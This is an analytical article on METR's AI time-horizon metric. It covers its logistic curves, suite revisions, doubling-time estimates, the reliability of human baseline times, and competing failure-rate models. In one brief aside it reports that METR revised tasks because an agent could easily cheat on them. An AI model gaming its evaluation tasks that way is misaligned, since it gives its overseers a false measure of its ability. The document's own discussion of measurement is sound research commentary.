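This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so their curves are about as steep as this one or somewhat flatter. At a ratio of six, *b* is about 0.54, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by roughly 40%.

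METR uses logistic curves, as item response theory does, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, not on how models perform. A ten-minute task that every model fails still counts as a ten-minute task, and the curve fits it poorly. The fit was good on average, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates in the original data. But tasks that take people equally long still varied widely in difficulty for models, and success rates dropped abruptly between the tasks under a minute and the longer ones, which came from a different collection.

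Two numbers can't describe every pattern of success, so a model's 80% horizon can shrink even though the model has hardly become worse at anything. Suppose the example model's chance of success on four-hour tasks rises from 20% to 33%, while its results on short tasks barely change. The best-fitting curve may now be flatter, with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a *b* of 0.5. The 50% horizon has grown by half, but the 80% horizon has shrunk from 15 minutes to about 13.

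METR's note acknowledged this problem and said that a more flexible curve would be better. METR had kept the simple curve partly because people could understand it and partly because there were too few tasks to support more parameters. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted flexible curves to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and their horizon estimates predicted success on held-out data better than METR's did.

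### Reading the result

METR's note describes a time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, where "serial" means one step after another. It does not measure how long the AI takes. Agents finish sooner than people, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A model's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, and looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again is unlikely to help a user whose task is one that the model failed every time.

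A model can also be too unreliable to take over tasks shorter than its horizon. The example model fails at one in five tasks that take a person 15 minutes. According to METR's note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to notice. On the example curve, the model reaches 98% only on tasks that take a person little more than a minute.

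Even that figure comes from extrapolating the formula beyond what the data support. METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

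The 50% horizon is uncertain too. METR estimates the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. It repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts at random, so that some appear more than once and others are left out, and fits the curve again each time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

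The interval widens as models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the suite. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length where there are few or no tasks, and a handful of results can move the crossing a long way. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

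### From one horizon to a trend

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. In the original paper, the line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, an increase of about 3,300 times, or nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

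The slope of the line is more certain than any single point on it, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. But an error that affects only the long tasks does change the slope, because only recent models succeed at many of them. For example, if METR happened to pick long tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model that can attempt them would get too high a horizon.

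Kwa and colleagues varied how they weighted the tasks and fitted the line, and the doubling time hardly changed. Using 80% horizons, they got a doubling time of 204 days. METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the horizons show no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

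Changing the tasks made a much larger difference. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suggested that the human times for SWE-bench might be too low, particularly for the easier tasks. That would make the horizons of the earlier, weaker models too short, so later growth would look faster than it was.

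### Three versions of the suite

METR published the original method in March 2025, using 170 tasks, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, it replaced the task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of those it kept, often because the instructions were confusing, the marking was faulty or an agent could easily cheat.

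The main purpose was to measure stronger models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, less than half as wide as before. But METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

The new suite also changed the trend. Older models' horizons fell, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The gap between old and new models therefore widened, and the doubling time for models since 2023 became about a fifth shorter. METR gives these doubling times:

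| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 onwards agree partly because both use the original horizons for the pre-2023 models, which METR didn't retest. The first figure differs from the paper's 207 days because METR had added more models by then.

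METR noted that the new doubling time for models since 2023 lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks carried over from the original, some with revisions. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

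The starting date affects the doubling time even more than the suite does. On the original tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of between three and four at the first rate and about ten at the second. "The METR doubling time" is therefore ambiguous without the period and the suite.

In the third version, released on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is nearly three and a half eight-hour days, so popular accounts that call it a "work week" overstate it.

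Much of the new range depends on estimated human times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Models did worse on these than on coding, and the 27-hour figure doesn't cover that kind of work.

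The drop in doubling time from seven months in 2025 to 3.6 months in the third version is not good evidence that progress has nearly doubled in speed, because the seven months described progress since 2019. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the figures Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and since 2024. Most of the drop was therefore already visible in January, when METR left out older models. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which matches the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023 but not the headline result of the 2025 paper.

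Comparing two headline horizons doesn't settle the question either. The best public model had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours by November 2026 took about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is longer than 3.6 months, but the two horizons come from different task suites, and a fitted trend uses all the leading models in its period, not just the first and last.

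*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is an outside test of METR's analysis, which treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less robust. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias. If METR had stronger baseliners attempt the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

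## How reliable are the human times behind the numbers?

For most tasks longer than a minute, METR's human time comes from a few attempts or from an estimate. Its data show signs that the people it timed were slower than the engineers readers have in mind, which would make the horizons too long. There are also signs that METR kept quick attempts and discarded slow ones, which would make the horizons too short.

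### Who the baseliners were

For the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used human times that METR had already collected. Nathan Witkin compiled the details in *Against the METR graph*, an article for Transformer. About 140 engineers made 563 attempts. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating.

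Witkin calculated that the original time-horizon study had about three successful human attempts per HCAST task by dividing 286 successes by 97 tasks. But 21 of those tasks had no successful attempt, so the other 76 averaged nearly four. Nguyen and Fithian say that a task in the 228-task suite of 2026 typically has about four attempts, including failures.

Witkin objects that a few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers, let alone "humans". This is a fair criticism of METR's publicity, which referred simply to humans. But METR deliberately times people with relevant expertise, which many engineers in a random sample would lack. It is harder to tell whether METR's recruits are typical even of skilled professionals. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in a METR note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

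The people being timed and the steps included in their times also change with task length. For tasks under a minute, METR timed its own employees with a custom web page, counting only the time they spent reading the question and choosing an answer. Times for longer tasks also included reading the instructions and working out how to submit. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that these extra steps took up between a quarter and three quarters of the time on many tasks of five to fifteen minutes. A "ten-minute task" may therefore contain only a few minutes of programming.

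### Did hourly pay slow people down?

METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin argues that this rewarded them for taking longer. METR also paid everyone who succeeded a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person to succeed received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is four hours. Someone who succeeds in three hours without being the fastest earns $240 in wages and a $160 bonus, or $400. Someone who succeeds in five hours earns $400 in wages and the same bonus, or $560. The slower worker makes more from the task, as Witkin says, but the faster one makes about $133 an hour and the slower one $112. Working slowly therefore makes sense financially only if people have nothing else to do with the time they would save.

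Kwa and colleagues describe a different problem with the pay. They say it encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. If other tasks were waiting, baseliners had less reason to stretch out the ones they could do. The pay could still have slowed some of them down, but it probably did more to increase the number of failures.

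### Why METR averages only the successes

Baseliners often failed the HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues report about 460 attempts, which makes the success rate 62%, and on the longer tasks it was often below 50%. METR's larger total of 558 attempts appears to include the RE-Bench problems, which set no target to reach.

METR left failed attempts out of the human times for two reasons. First, using them would take many more attempts per task, a reason Rein also gave. Second, many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to an AI. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

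Leaving out failed attempts makes the human times too short. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successes is about 2.4 hours. The third person's attempt suggests that they would have needed more than six hours, and counting it as exactly six raises the mean to 3.3 hours. *Survival analysis* is a set of methods for durations known only to exceed some value, such as the survival times of patients still alive when a medical trial ends. Kwa wrote that applying it to failed attempts would increase the measured task lengths.

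If tasks take people longer than METR's figures suggest, models that complete them should have longer time horizons, so averaging only the successful human attempts understates AI ability. The bias is probably greatest for long tasks, because people fail those most often. Only recent models succeed at many long tasks, so Kwa and colleagues think they may also have underestimated how fast models are improving.

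METR's second reason is weaker than its first. An AI doesn't get bored or look for better-paid work, but it does give up. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task prematurely in half of them. METR counts such attempts against the model but excludes similar human attempts when it calculates the human time.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

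Kwa and colleagues also fitted a success curve to the baseliners' attempts, as if the baseliners were another AI model. This gave the baseliners a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight hours because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

The same paper puts o3's horizon at 110 minutes, above the 1.5 hours for skilled engineers, but the data can't support the conclusion that AI had overtaken them by spring 2025. Someone who left a two-hour task after twenty minutes counts as a failure even if they could have finished it, and someone facing a 20-hour task would usually have run out of paid time. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low for reasons like these. It would also be wrong to divide a recent model's 27 hours by 1.5 and call the model eighteen times as capable as an engineer.

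The result does show that "a four-hour task" is a misleading name. In METR's data, it means a task that took about four hours for the people who finished it, and many of the baseliners hired to do it didn't finish. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks may therefore do as well as the baseliners did. A reader would probably assume that a competent person reliably finishes such a task in an afternoon.

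*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses this observation to build a different measure. It compares each model's success curve with the baseliners' curve to find the longest tasks on which the model is still more reliable than people. The length of these tasks doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Extrapolating the faster trend suggests that AI would match human reliability at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

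Comparing AI with people's actual reliability is more principled than choosing a 50% or 80% threshold, but the estimate depends entirely on the failures that METR distrusts. The crossing point is also hard to locate because the two curves fall at similar rates. If long tasks had paid baseliners better and fewer of them had quit, the human curve would be higher and the curves could cross at a much shorter task length. The 1.9-month figure is therefore much less secure than METR's own doubling times.

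### How long is a task for someone who knows the project?

METR tested how much familiarity with a project matters by using real issues from one of its own code repositories. It compared the time its *maintainers*, the staff who look after the code, took to fix an issue with the time its outside contractors took. Maintainers then graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. Four comparisons were possible:

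| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Grade for the contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | Acceptable as it was |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | Needed changes first |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | Acceptable as it was (slightly different version) |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | Acceptable, with small flaws |

Kwa and colleagues report that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. The contractor on issue 8 spent 113 minutes without producing an acceptable fix, so the true ratio there is probably larger.

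Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files. Three AI models from 2024 made a total of about 30 attempts at it and never fully succeeded. One of them, o1, had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so a five-minute task should have been easy for it and a 93-minute task hard. Across the issues, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but were lower than expected from the maintainers' times.

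Contractor time predicted the models' success better here, although contractors and models had different difficulties. Contractors often didn't know the tools or statistical methods that the code used. The models had this knowledge but handled the wider context of a real codebase poorly.

The 5-to-18-fold gap, which Witkin treats as proof that METR's human times are inflated "possibly by quite a lot", should be much smaller on METR's own suite. METR designs the suite's tasks to need little context, whereas these issues came from a live project. The gap on the suite probably isn't zero, though. In the recordings, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic between machines. A specialist who had done it the week before would have been quicker.

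A single task therefore has at least two human times, and the time horizon should refer to the newcomer's. An AI agent usually starts a task without having worked on the project before, as a skilled newcomer does. METR can also hire newcomers for any task it invents, while such tasks have no insiders. The evidence from the repository also supports using the newcomer's time, although four issues and three old models are a small basis for a rule.

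An employer deciding what to delegate needs to know how long the task would take an insider, because the alternative to the AI is often someone who already knows the code. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a baseliner five hours and a more expert engineer one hour. An AI that completes it saves the company an hour of that engineer's work, minus the time spent checking the result.

Applying the repository ratios to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported would give 1.5 to 5.4 hours of insider time. This is closer to a worst case than an estimate, because METR's tasks need less context than the repository issues. If the ratio stayed fixed while newcomer-time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, insider-time horizons would double at the same rate but reach any given length 8 to 15 months later.

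### Tasks nobody timed successfully

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66. These include the 26 long tasks with estimated times in METR's January 2026 suite, which leaves about 40 among the 197 shorter tasks. METR therefore estimated the times for about a fifth of the shorter tasks and more than four fifths of the long ones.

These estimates are informed guesses. For the original suite, METR based them on how long similar tasks had taken and on trial runs that didn't follow the normal timing rules. Cotra called the human times for the long tasks "guesstimated" and gave this as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

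Estimates of human time can distort a trend, and may have done so for SWE-bench Verified. Its annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates, especially on the easiest repairs.

METR uses estimates mainly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. At HCAST's rates, one attempt at a task that takes 32 hours, or four working days, would cost $1,600 to $3,200 before bonuses. If half the attempts fail, METR would need about six to get three successes, which would cost $9,600 to $19,200 if everyone used the full time. Timing people on thirteen such tasks would take about as long as the 2,529 hours of human work METR collected for the original suite.

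Kwa wrote that METR did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both so expensive. That was reasonable for finding a trend that ran from seconds to hours. It is much less satisfactory now that the best models' horizons are in a range where METR has few measured human times.

### How much would errors in human time change the results?

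Witkin noted that METR's confidence intervals don't account for errors in the human times, and predicted that intervals for those times would be "enormous" because there were so few attempts per task.

When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times in November 2026, the horizons' confidence intervals became only 14% wider. The increase was small because a horizon depends on many tasks. If one task's human time is too long because a slow person attempted it, another task's is probably too short, so much of the error cancels out.

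Errors that affect every task in the same direction don't cancel. They could arise if METR's whole pool of baseliners were unusually slow or fast. ErnestScribbler considered an error of this kind as large as the typical spread between individual baseliners. It would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62. Witkin was therefore wrong about the effect of random error, but right that the published intervals leave out a large uncertainty.

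Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. For comparison, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. How people who gave up are counted therefore affects the horizons more than that mistake did.

These corrections look smaller beside the speed of progress. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, and the adjustment for failures equals one or two months. Such errors are tolerable when estimating roughly when AI will reach month-long tasks, but not when judging whether a particular model can take over a particular employee's work.

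The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, even though it hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's variations. Suppose that in one year the best AI goes from one-hour tasks to tasks that took stronger people eight hours. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the longer tasks would have taken METR's ordinary baseliners sixteen hours, there were really four doublings, or one every three months. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

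### Can the trend survive bad baselines?

Defenders of the graph often reply to Witkin that errors shared by all the human times leave the trend unchanged. Witkin accepts the logic but doubts that the errors are shared equally. He suggests that there is a limit to how fast even an expert can do a very short task, whereas someone with the right speciality may do a long task much faster. If so, METR has overstated the human times for long tasks by more than those for short ones, and AI has improved more slowly than the graph indicates.

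METR's published evidence offers little support for this pattern. Time spent reading instructions inflates the measured times for five-minute tasks proportionally more than those for five-hour tasks, which would make growth look too slow. In the repository test, the maintainers' advantage was greatest on the issues they could fix in five minutes. But neither finding covers tasks of ten hours or more, so Witkin could still be right about the range that now matters most.

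Kwa answered more directly in a note that addressed critics in general and didn't name Witkin. He wrote that adding random errors to the human times had barely changed METR's results. He argued that even errors that grew with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If METR had rated the longest tasks at four times their true length and the shortest ones correctly, the error would account for only two of those 13 doublings and change the long-run trend by about 15%. Kwa's defence works on this point, and Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the graph "cannot be saved".

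The defence is much weaker for recent progress, because the best public model's rise from one hour to 27 covers fewer than five doublings, at 4.2 months each. Suppose METR's times are right for the one-hour tasks but wrong for the tasks at the top of that range. If those longer tasks take people a quarter of the time METR thought, each doubling took more than seven months. If they take four times as long, each doubling took about three months. A fourfold error is large, but METR has few measured times in this range that could rule it out.

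Kwa conceded a version of this point. He credited his colleague Tom Cunningham with noting that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The human times are therefore good enough to show that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but they are weaker evidence that growth has recently sped up.

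METR could reduce the uncertainty without timing people on every long task. It could randomly select a few tasks whose times were only estimated and pay several qualified people to finish them, with no easier work to switch to. To check for the bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test, it could also randomly assign those people to tasks of different lengths within their speciality.

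## Does each doubling of task length mean the same gain in ability?

METR's chart gives every doubling of the time horizon the same height, so going from two-hour to four-hour tasks looks like as much progress as going from ten hours to twenty. Even if human times were measured perfectly, the two gains might not be equal. That depends on how much harder tasks get for an AI as they take people longer, and on what "the same gain" means.

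### Lewis's argument against every scale

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Getting from a test score to a claim about capability takes two inferences, first from the score to the skill the test measures, and then from that skill to whatever you care about. Both inferences can be rough if you only want to know which of two models is better, but they must be almost exact if you want to know how much better it is.

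Someone who needs 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football ability is harder to compare this way. Lewis points out that Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional. Better players would mostly score higher on tests of sprinting and ball control, but you couldn't work out from the scores how much better Zidane was.

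Time horizons look more promising because hours have a true zero. But on the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that gain of 426 minutes would make a single version update a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is an odd result. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, but any steady exponential growth leads to the same kind of result. If horizons double every four months, the rise over the last four months always equals all the progress before it.

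A natural alternative is to measure ability by counting doublings of task length. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Lewis's essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* noted that METR's curve becomes straight once you take logarithms. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis is convenient for display but doesn't settle whether ability grows with the time horizon or with its logarithm.

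He leans towards the logarithm. He thinks the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, and that a less able person needs a constant multiple of an abler person's time. Psychologists find roughly this pattern in data ranging from reaction times to untimed online tests. If he is right, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and exponential growth in horizons means roughly steady growth in ability. Lewis regards the choice between the two readings as a matter of taste, since both fit the numbers.

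### What the order of models still supports

If only the order of models on a test is trustworthy, claims such as "AI progress is accelerating" and "this was the biggest leap yet" depend on the choice of scale. For example, suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 40. The gains are 10 and then 20, so progress seems to be speeding up. Taking the logarithms of the scores makes the two gains equal, and other transformations that preserve the ranking make the second gain smaller than the first.

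Some claims hold even if equal steps on a scale don't represent equal gains in ability. You can still say that a model has passed a fixed bar, and when. You can also measure gaps in months. If an open model in August matches a score that a closed model reached in February, it is six months behind on that test. METR's doubling time also holds as a statement about tasks. Every few months, the tasks that AI completes half the time double in length, measured by how long they take people, but it doesn't follow that AI has become twice as good.

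Even the order of two models by ability can be uncertain. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was, in the author's view, obviously more capable.

Lewis thinks people can often rank the gaps between things, in addition to the things themselves. The difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States, though nobody can say how many times larger. Similarly, we can be confident that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between two consecutive versions of Claude.

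Researchers can also test one sense in which each doubling is an equal step. If all models' success curves are equally steep, METR's formula implies that doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success by the same factor on every task. For example, if a model has a one-hour horizon and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length, raising its horizon to two hours would double its odds on both a ten-minute task and a ten-hour task. METR found that giving all models the same steepness predicted unseen results better than fitting a separate steepness to each, so the assumption is reasonable.

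In this sense, going from one hour to two is the same gain as going from ten hours to twenty, if each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Even then, Lewis's second link would still be missing, because a model with twice the odds of passing METR's tasks isn't necessarily twice as useful. But we can use the data to test whether each doubling adds the same difficulty.

### Converting human time into difficulty

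METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's January 2026 suite of 228 tasks and the results of 26 AIs. Their main model, a form of item response theory, allows expected difficulty to follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time increases. It also allows individual tasks and families of similar tasks to be harder or easier than the curve predicts.

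METR had tried flexible curves, but they did not improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian, who fitted one curve to all 26 AIs, think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI.

The resulting curve, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For the AIs in the data, a half-hour task was on average only slightly harder than a two-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

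The flat stretch matters most for GPT-4-era models. Six models in the data had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their re-estimated horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why the curve flattens there. One possibility is that time is a poor guide to difficulty for such short tasks, because reading the instructions and working out how to submit take up a large and varying share of the time. Two ten-minute tasks could therefore contain very different amounts of programming.

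The paper proposes two tests for any unit of this kind. One is *predictiveness*, which is whether you can predict from human time which tasks an AI will complete. For example, model A might succeed on 50% of four-minute tasks and 47% of 15-minute tasks, and model B on 53% and 50%. B's horizon would then be almost four times as long as A's, even though B is only three percentage points more likely to succeed at either length.

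A scale has *comparability* if the same multiple means the same gain everywhere on it. METR's suite is predictive overall but not between 2 and 30 minutes, so jumps in that range also can't be compared with jumps elsewhere.

METR had already used a simpler test of whether task length predicts failure. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, the odds of failure rose by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of human time. The average factor on METR's own suite was about 1.8. But this rule checks the whole range of task lengths at once, so it can't detect a stretch in the middle where the odds of failure stay flat.

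The same thing could happen on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data end at about 30 hours of human time, and they see no reason to expect in advance that the line stays straight beyond that. If the curve flattened between two days and two weeks, a slight improvement could carry a model's horizon across the whole range in one release. If it steepened, horizons would stall while models kept improving. Their data also stop with the models of May 2026, so they don't show whether the doublings METR reported in November were easy or hard.

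### METR's plot without the minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also drew the chart without converting anything into human time. They shifted and stretched the scale of the AIs' ability scores to fit METR's horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale, as closely as possible. The ability scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's figures (R² = 0.996), a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons achieved.

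This happens because METR's straight line can't follow the flat stretch. METR's method in effect estimates ability from a model's results on all the tasks, then labels it in minutes as if difficulty rose evenly. The labels are about right where difficulty does rise evenly, but wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian therefore suggest that METR's figures may be valuable as measurements of ability even where they aren't accurate time horizons.

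Lewis found something similar by counting the tasks each model completed. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed. *How to game the METR plot* had already raised the suspicion that the horizon might add little information to a plain accuracy score.

The exponential curve gets its shape partly from METR's choice of tasks. If each doubling of human time contains the same number of tasks, a model that masters tasks twice as long passes a fixed extra share of the suite, so steady growth in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon. But METR timed people separately, and the AIs could have failed the tasks in an order unrelated to those times. Lewis accepts that the close relation between human times and AI failures is a real finding.

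The minutes also make the scores easier to understand. The Lexile Framework, which Nguyen and Fithian cite as a precedent, does the same for reading. It rates texts by features such as sentence length and word frequency, and places readers on the same scale according to the texts they can understand. A teacher can use a child's Lexile score to choose a book, which would be hard to do with an ability score of 1.3. The conversion is useful as long as nobody assumes that a 100-point gain is the same improvement for a beginner and a fluent reader.

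### How the assumed curve changes the 80% horizon

METR calculates a model's 80% horizon from the same logistic curve as its 50% horizon. A different curve fitted to the same results can give a different 80% horizon, even if the 50% horizon is the same.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler curve, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to get through both days.

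Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one task length would succeed 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time at three times that length. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons at 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data, and that his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one parameter instead of two. The model also suggested a mechanism, that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and agents rarely recover after failing one.

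The curve also implies how far higher reliability lags behind 50% reliability. At the seven-month doubling time METR then reported, the 80% horizon would reach any given task length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it about four years after the 50% horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lags would be about six months and 22 months.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, *k*, lets the failure rate change during a task. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's constant-rate model, and a lower value means that failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Every AI had a *k* below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He estimated that *k* is 0.37 for people and typically about 0.6 for AIs.

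Here is what the three curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour. The logistic column again assumes that the odds halve with each doubling:

| | Logistic | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Chance of success on a four-hour task | 20% | 6% | 20% |

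The logistic and Weibull curves agree about the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. Ord estimates that the factor is about twenty for the curves fitted to real models. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven models better than the other did, and estimated that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell them apart at very low failure rates. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is a serious gap because a lot of useful work requires at least that reliability.

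Hamilton took the falling failure rate as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. Ord's original paper had mentioned that the rate could also fall because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents would fail the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate would fall even if the rate within each task were constant. Nguyen and Fithian's data make this plausible. When an AI attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve. An AI's success seems to depend more on which task it gets than on chance during the attempt.

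METR tried eleven alternative methods. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the error in the 80% figures is much larger.

A model can do better on some tasks and no worse on any others, and still get a shorter headline (50%) horizon, which is a problem for anyone who treats the horizon as a measure of ability. In one check, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left the rest alone. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, so removing them made it steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

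### Where the AI's curve crosses the human one

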